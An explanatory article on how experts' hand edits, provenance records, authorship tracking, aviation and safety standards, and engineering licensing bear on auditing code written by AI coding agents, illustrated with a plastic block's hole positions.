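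Telling the agent about an edit may not be enough to protect it. In a test with four of the models, inserting the wrong code lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points when done silently and by 1.5 to 12.0 points when done with a message. A message that gives the reason, such as "the 2 cm is the plastic between the rim and the edge", would probably do more to protect a correct edit, because it gives the agent a requirement to check the code against. The expert can also add the same sentence to the specification.

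### Whether editing by hand preserves understanding

Supporters of hand editing also argue that it helps maintain the expert's knowledge of the program. Someone who has worked out why the holes belong at (3, 7) and (7, 3) should find it easier to change the part later, or to notice an agent's mistakes. This is plausible, but the studies of developers' edits measured code, costs and complaints, and did not test what the developers understood afterwards.

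Core developers modified more of the agents' work than peripheral developers did, but that doesn't settle whether editing adds to a developer's knowledge of the project. Core developers already knew their projects better, which may be why they edited more.

Developers also use agents to understand code. In SWE-chat, requests to explain existing code or behaviour were the most common specific kind of request, at 18.2% of prompts. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or finding bugs.

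A shared record of the design might help people who don't edit the code. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), ten people tried a system with such a record on their own projects and reported that they understood the agents' changes more clearly and quickly. But people can misjudge their own understanding. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code but felt more confident that it was secure.

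How much thought a fix requires from the expert may matter more than who types it. Replacing an 8 with a 7 requires little. Working out the rule for the holes requires more, and the same amount whether the expert writes the rule in code or dictates it to an agent. Researchers could test this by having some engineers correct the block by hand and others correct it by instructing an agent, then asking both groups a week later where the holes should go in a 14 cm block.

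## What record an audit needs, and who answers for the result

Auditors check whether a company had good grounds for relying on a part or program, for example before certification or after an accident. They work from a provenance record, a history of who or what wrote each piece of code, why, and what evidence led someone to accept it. An auditor may open the file two years after an engineer corrects the block, so the reason for the correction needs to be in writing.

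For the hole positions in the corrected block, the record could be as short as this:

| What the auditor asks | Answer for the hole positions |
|---|---|
| Which requirement does this code serve? | Leave 2 cm of plastic between the rim of each hole and the nearest edge |
| Who or what wrote it? | The agent wrote (2, 8) and (8, 2), and an engineer replaced them with a formula |
| What evidence supported accepting it? | A measurement of 2 cm at both holes, made on this version of the program |
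| What changed afterwards? | The length went from 10 to 14 cm, and someone repeated the measurement |

Editable code makes an audit record easier to keep because a single line, such as `e = gap + d / 2`, can have its own entry, and a diff shows when that line changes. An STL file contains only triangles, so its record would have to refer to the whole part.

### When nobody records an edit

Test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose a firm simulates the corrected block under load and files the report. An engineer later changes d from 2 to 3 so that a thicker bolt fits. The formula moves the holes to keep 2 cm of plastic beside each one, but a cross-section through the middle of a hole now has 7 cm of solid plastic instead of 8. The report therefore describes a stronger block than the one the firm is making, and nothing in the file shows the difference.

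An edit can also make the recorded link between code and a requirement misleading. If someone replaces the formula for the hole positions with fixed coordinates and the block is later made longer, one hole will no longer be in its corner, but the record will still link that line of code to the rule about 2 cm of plastic in each corner.

An easy safeguard is to store a hash of the program with every test result. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. If the current program's hash doesn't match the one in the report, the auditor knows the test covered another version. But correcting a spelling mistake in a comment also changes the hash, so someone has to decide which tests to repeat.

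Aviation engineers call that decision a change impact analysis. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular for makers of aircraft software. Developers who modify approved software work out what the change affects and what they need to verify again. For the wider holes, that means repeating the load simulation as well as the measurement.

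NASA allows hand edits to generated code as long as they are recorded. Under Revision D of its software requirements, project managers must set procedures for "making manual changes to auto-generated source code" and keep controlled versions of the generator's input, its output and any later modifications. NASA also wants access to the models that a generator turns into code, partly so that engineers can change the model and generate the code again. These rules cover NASA's own projects, and its guidance describes generators that translate a model of a system into code, but the rules would suit an AI agent just as well.

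### TraceCoder: a history for every snippet

Most coding agents discard the history of their repairs. An agent may fail a test, rewrite a line and pass, but the finished program doesn't show which test led to the change. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps this history in a database.

A language model writes the program, and the same model or a second one writes tests, each with an input and the expected output. The software stores the program as snippets and runs the tests. When a test fails, the model receives the failure message, explains the cause and rewrites the code.

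The software then compares the two versions. Unchanged snippets keep their entries. For a changed snippet, the software marks the old entry as disabled, keeps its text, and adds a new entry that links to the old one. It also stores the failed test, the round number, the failure message and the model's explanation. The failure message goes straight from the testing tool to the database, so the model can't reword it.

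Each snippet needs an address that stays the same when the code around it changes. Line numbers don't work because one new line at the top shifts all the others. TraceCoder gives snippets short text keys that sort in the same order as the snippets. The first snippet gets the key V, and one added after it gets k. A snippet inserted between them later can get c without changing the other two keys, because computers sort capital letters before lowercase ones and c comes before k.

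To recover the program as it stood after round r, the software takes every snippet that satisfies

round created ≤ r < round disabled

and arranges them by key. Snippets that nobody has disabled always satisfy the second half.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small Python tasks, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals. Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests. Eighteen programs passed the first set of tests, two needed one round of repair, and ten used all six rounds allowed. On average, 30% of the snippets had a repair history. The typical database took up about 54 kilobytes, so storage is not an obstacle.

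The paper is better evidence for the design than for the numbers. In one case study, a calculator program took six rounds and had 53.7% of its lines changed, but the results tables give 0% and 25% for the same task. Alssadi and colleagues call the case studies illustrative.

The history can also mislead a reader about which code to trust. Alssadi and colleagues interpret a snippet with no repairs as code the model got right the first time. In the block, the line with (2, 8) and (8, 2) would have no repairs, because the program ran and no test measured the plastic. A viewer that colours lines by how often they changed would make this faulty line look like one of the safest.

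In several runs, the model wrote tests that expected an incorrect output, so the database could record a bad reason for a change. The paper doesn't explain how to record a hand edit, which is often made without a failed test. No auditors tried the system.

### AuditCoder: responsibilities before code

TraceCoder attaches reasons to code after a test fails. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) has the agent decide the purpose of each piece of code before writing any of it.

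A planning model divides the task into units and gives each a permanent ID. It also writes a contract for each unit, which states its inputs, its required outputs and the conditions that must hold. For the block, unit 1 might build the box, unit 2 calculate the hole positions and unit 3 drill the holes. Unit 2's contract would include the 2 cm of plastic. Agents then write the code, and a map assigns every registered piece of it, including small helper functions, to exactly one unit.

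A language model judges whether each unit of the program meets its contract, and the system runs the whole program on examples. If an example fails, the system uses fixed rules to look for the unit responsible. It checks the error message first, then excessive use of time or memory, and then the language model's objections. If the evidence doesn't clearly identify a unit or a connected group of units, the system makes no repair.

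Otherwise, it declares which units the repair may change. Any extension has to go into the record with a reason. If R is the set of units open to repair, the code c of every other unit v stays exactly as it was:

c′(v) = c(v) for every v outside R

In the block, a measurement of 1 cm would open unit 2 for repair, and the agent could not change the box or the drilling. The system then reruns all the examples. It accepts the repair only if the results are strictly better than before, and otherwise restores the earlier version.

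The restrictions did little harm to performance. On 200 programming problems with at most one round of feedback, AuditCoder solved 89.0% using a DeepSeek model, compared with 87.0% for the best competing system. On a second benchmark, it scored 90.0% against 91.0%. Huang and colleagues then used software to audit the 200 DeepSeek runs from their stored records.

| What the audit checked | Result |
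|---|---|
| Fields filled in for each lowest-level unit | 97.25% on average |
| Task records with consistent links and order | 185 of 200 |
| Failing programs for which the rules chose units to repair | 44 of 52 |
| Repairs that then passed hidden tests | 30 of 44 |
| Rejected repairs after which the earlier version came back intact | 14 of 14 |

A filled-in field isn't necessarily a correct one, since unit 2's contract could measure the 2 cm to the wrong point.

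The repairs were also larger than they first appear. They opened 22% of a program's units on average, and the final programs differed from the earlier ones in 38% of their lines. But that second average includes the 14 rejected repairs, which changed nothing. For the 30 accepted ones, the figure is

38% × 44/30 ≈ 56%

An auditor would therefore have to review more than half the lines of a typical repaired program.

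In a separate test, the researchers planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. The system chose units to repair in 93 cases, and 88 of those choices included the faulty unit, according to a manual inspection. It repaired 85 of the faults, about the same as the two best competitors (86 and 87), which didn't limit their repairs to chosen units.

People only checked where the planted faults were. Huang and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the records help developers review code more accurately or trust it more appropriately, so neither design has evidence from human auditors. Both designs also handle repairs made by a model, so a company that lets experts edit the code would need to add a way to assign each hand edit to a unit and rerun the checks.

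### Recording who wrote each line

Git, the most common software for storing versions of code, already records a person's name for the last change to each line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, points out that the name doesn't show whether that person or an AI agent made the change.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a hash that helps software find the lines if they move. Cursor says the format doesn't assess the quality of the code or settle who owns it.

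The labels identify who typed the code, which may differ from who made the decision. If an engineer retypes one coordinate in the block, the line becomes "mixed", but if the engineer tells the agent to type the same number, the line stays "AI". The linked conversation would show that the engineer chose the number, provided the company keeps the conversation. Cursor leaves storage to whoever adopts the format.

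Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, creates such records automatically. After an agent edits a file, the tool marks the new lines as AI-written, and it counts any changes a person makes between the agent's turns as human. When the developer saves a version, the tool attaches the record to it as a note, and updates the record if the developer later combines or reorders versions.

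The tool can lose the record when someone renames a file with Git's own command. According to an older list of limitations from Git AI, copying and pasting AI code also loses the record, and the tool may label AI lines as human-written after a program tidies the code's spacing. That mislabeling could matter in an audit, because someone might assume that a person had thought about those lines.

Authorship is difficult to work out afterwards. *AgenTag* (2026) describes software that looks for undisclosed AI authorship in the text of a pull request. It scores 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, which may be good enough for statistics but not for deciding who wrote a particular line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 200 pull requests that a research dataset listed as human. In 5.5% of them, the pull request itself showed that an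 AI tool had written the code or the description. The real share may be higher, because an agent on a developer's own computer may leave no trace.

A typed name is also weak evidence. Many projects ask developers to add a "Signed-off-by" line, but *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft technical proposal, notes that this line is "whatever the committer types". A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence of who submitted the code because it ties the version to someone's key, but it doesn't show whether that person read the code.

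### What standards and law require

The rules that might apply to generated engineering code cover different things, and none of them requires an expert to edit it.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software on board civil aircraft | Evidence for each objective, including code reviews at the higher safety levels |
| DO-330 | Tools for making or checking such software | Evidence about the tool, if nobody verifies its output |
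| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general, such as an emergency stop in a factory | Evidence, with code inspection among the recommended methods |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic safety systems in road vehicles | Evidence, with code inspection among the recommended methods |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems while they are in use | People who can understand, override and stop the system |

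The script for the block would probably fall outside all of them, because it only describes a piece of plastic and nobody installs it in an aircraft or a car. A program that controls an aircraft's motor is more likely to be covered.

DO-178C is an industry standard that the FAA accepts as one way to show that aircraft software meets the regulations, though developers can propose another. It sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and describes the evidence developers should produce. It has four levels with objectives, from A, for the most dangerous failures, to D.

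An FAA report reconstructs the argument behind these objectives. At Level D, the argument has two main steps: the software requirements must correctly express what the larger system needs, and the finished program must meet those requirements. The evidence includes test results and trace data, which link requirements to the work that implements and tests them. Reading the source code isn't part of the Level D argument. At higher levels, developers must also meet objectives for reviewing and analysing source code, which the standard covers in a separate section, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

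According to the report, both steps are necessary because a program could meet every software requirement and still fail at its job if those requirements were wrong.

Developers may rely on a tool without checking its output only if they first qualify it, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted for that job. Rapita Systems, which sells testing software, says the same principle applies under ISO 26262. The amount of evidence needed depends on the possible damage. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-178C has three criteria that developers combine with the software's level to determine this amount.

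A tool that writes part of the aircraft's software could insert an error, while a testing tool could only miss one. Under the FAA's circular, a tool that writes Level A software therefore needs qualification at level 1, the strictest of five, and a testing tool needs level 4 or 5. Level 1 would be very hard for an AI agent to reach, partly because its developer may replace the model every few months, and a change to a qualified tool requires a new impact analysis. Verifying the agent's code is much more practical. DO-178C then doesn't require the agent to be qualified, though the tools that check the code may still need to be.

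IEC 61508 puts tools into three classes and sets the strictest requirements for those whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers. ISO 26262 classifies tools by whether a faulty one could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the team would be to notice. Both standards require an impact analysis of software changes, whether a person or an agent makes them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people who supervise it in use can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. Those people must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 doesn't require them to read or edit source code. A separate article requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs.

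The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and the safety of power and water supplies. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that writes CAD parts probably doesn't become high-risk just because a badly designed part could hurt someone. Article 14 would apply to an AI system that itself decided when a lift should brake.

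### The engineer who seals the design

Many engineering documents, such as plans for a bridge or a water system, need the seal of a licensed engineer. In the United States, that engineer must have "responsible charge" of the work, which involves more than approving the final drawings.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion. Its ethics board applied the definition to AI in a hypothetical case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer quickly reviews the plans, adjusts a few things for the site and sends them to the client. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

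The board concluded that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer committed misconduct by sealing the documents without responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board compared the tool to an engineering intern. An engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, question the recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it.

The definition excludes an engineer who only reviews documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process". This is a problem for anyone who plans to let an agent work alone and then approve the finished part. Someone who used the Honda system as intended would be in a better position, because they would have taken part from the first description to the last comment, even if they never opened the code.

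A North Carolina rule is more explicit about corrections. According to training slides from the state's transportation department, NCDOT, a licensee in responsible charge must exercise the authority to "review, change, reject or approve" work, both in progress and at the end. The licensee must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The rule doesn't specify how to make a change, so telling an agent to move a hole should count as much as typing the new position. Either way, an engineer who can't explain why the hole is there would have trouble answering those questions.

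The NSPE board was less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board said that AI had shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed it. In its formal conclusion, it said that engineers have no duty to tell a client unless the contract requires it, although openness is preferable when AI plays a large part. A provenance record would make disclosure easy whether or not it is required.

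The American Society of Civil Engineers takes a similar position. A 2024 policy of the society says AI can assist engineers but can't replace professional judgment, according to *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI* from the training company PDH-Pro. These opinions are influential but aren't law, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* says the board's opinions are not legal advice. Many states also exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so the block might never need a seal.

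### If no person has read the code

StrongDM's rule against human review means nobody could claim to have examined the program. Stanford Law School argues that this upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility. Product liability, professional licences and warranties all developed when someone had looked at the work. If unreviewed security software fails, the blame could fall on the engineers who set up the agents, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product.

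According to the article, a company selling the software could truthfully say that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and the scores were high enough. But customers have no standard for what score is high enough, and auditors have no established way to check whether the coding and testing agents make the same mistakes. The sales contract probably also has the same disclaimers that companies wrote for software that people had reviewed.

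The argument about liability is probably too strong. A customer who buys faulty software can usually turn first to the company that sold it, whether or not an employee read the code. Showing which decision caused the fault and dividing the cost between the seller and the model's supplier would be harder, and a good record would help with both.

Supporters of automatic checks can reply that test results and logs are often better evidence than a signature. In the NSPE case, the dimensions did not line up despite the engineer's approval. The experiment with 36 programmers showed that reviewers who read code also miss many faults. By contrast, anyone can rerun a stored test and check the result. The aviation standard supports part of this reply, because its objectives rest on evidence such as test results and trace data.

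But that evidence also needs sound reasoning to connect it to safety. The FAA report found that DO-178C often doesn't explain why meeting a set of objectives is enough to support the conclusion. For the block, someone would still have to decide where to measure the 2 cm from.

A signature is useful because it identifies a person who accepted that decision, can explain it and may lose a licence if it was careless. A company that doesn't read its code could still have a named engineer answer for the requirements, the choice of tests and the decision to release. Stanford Law School suggests that such a company might eventually offer a warranty based on its test results, but says that insurers have no category for software produced this way and that investors would see the warranty as an extra liability.
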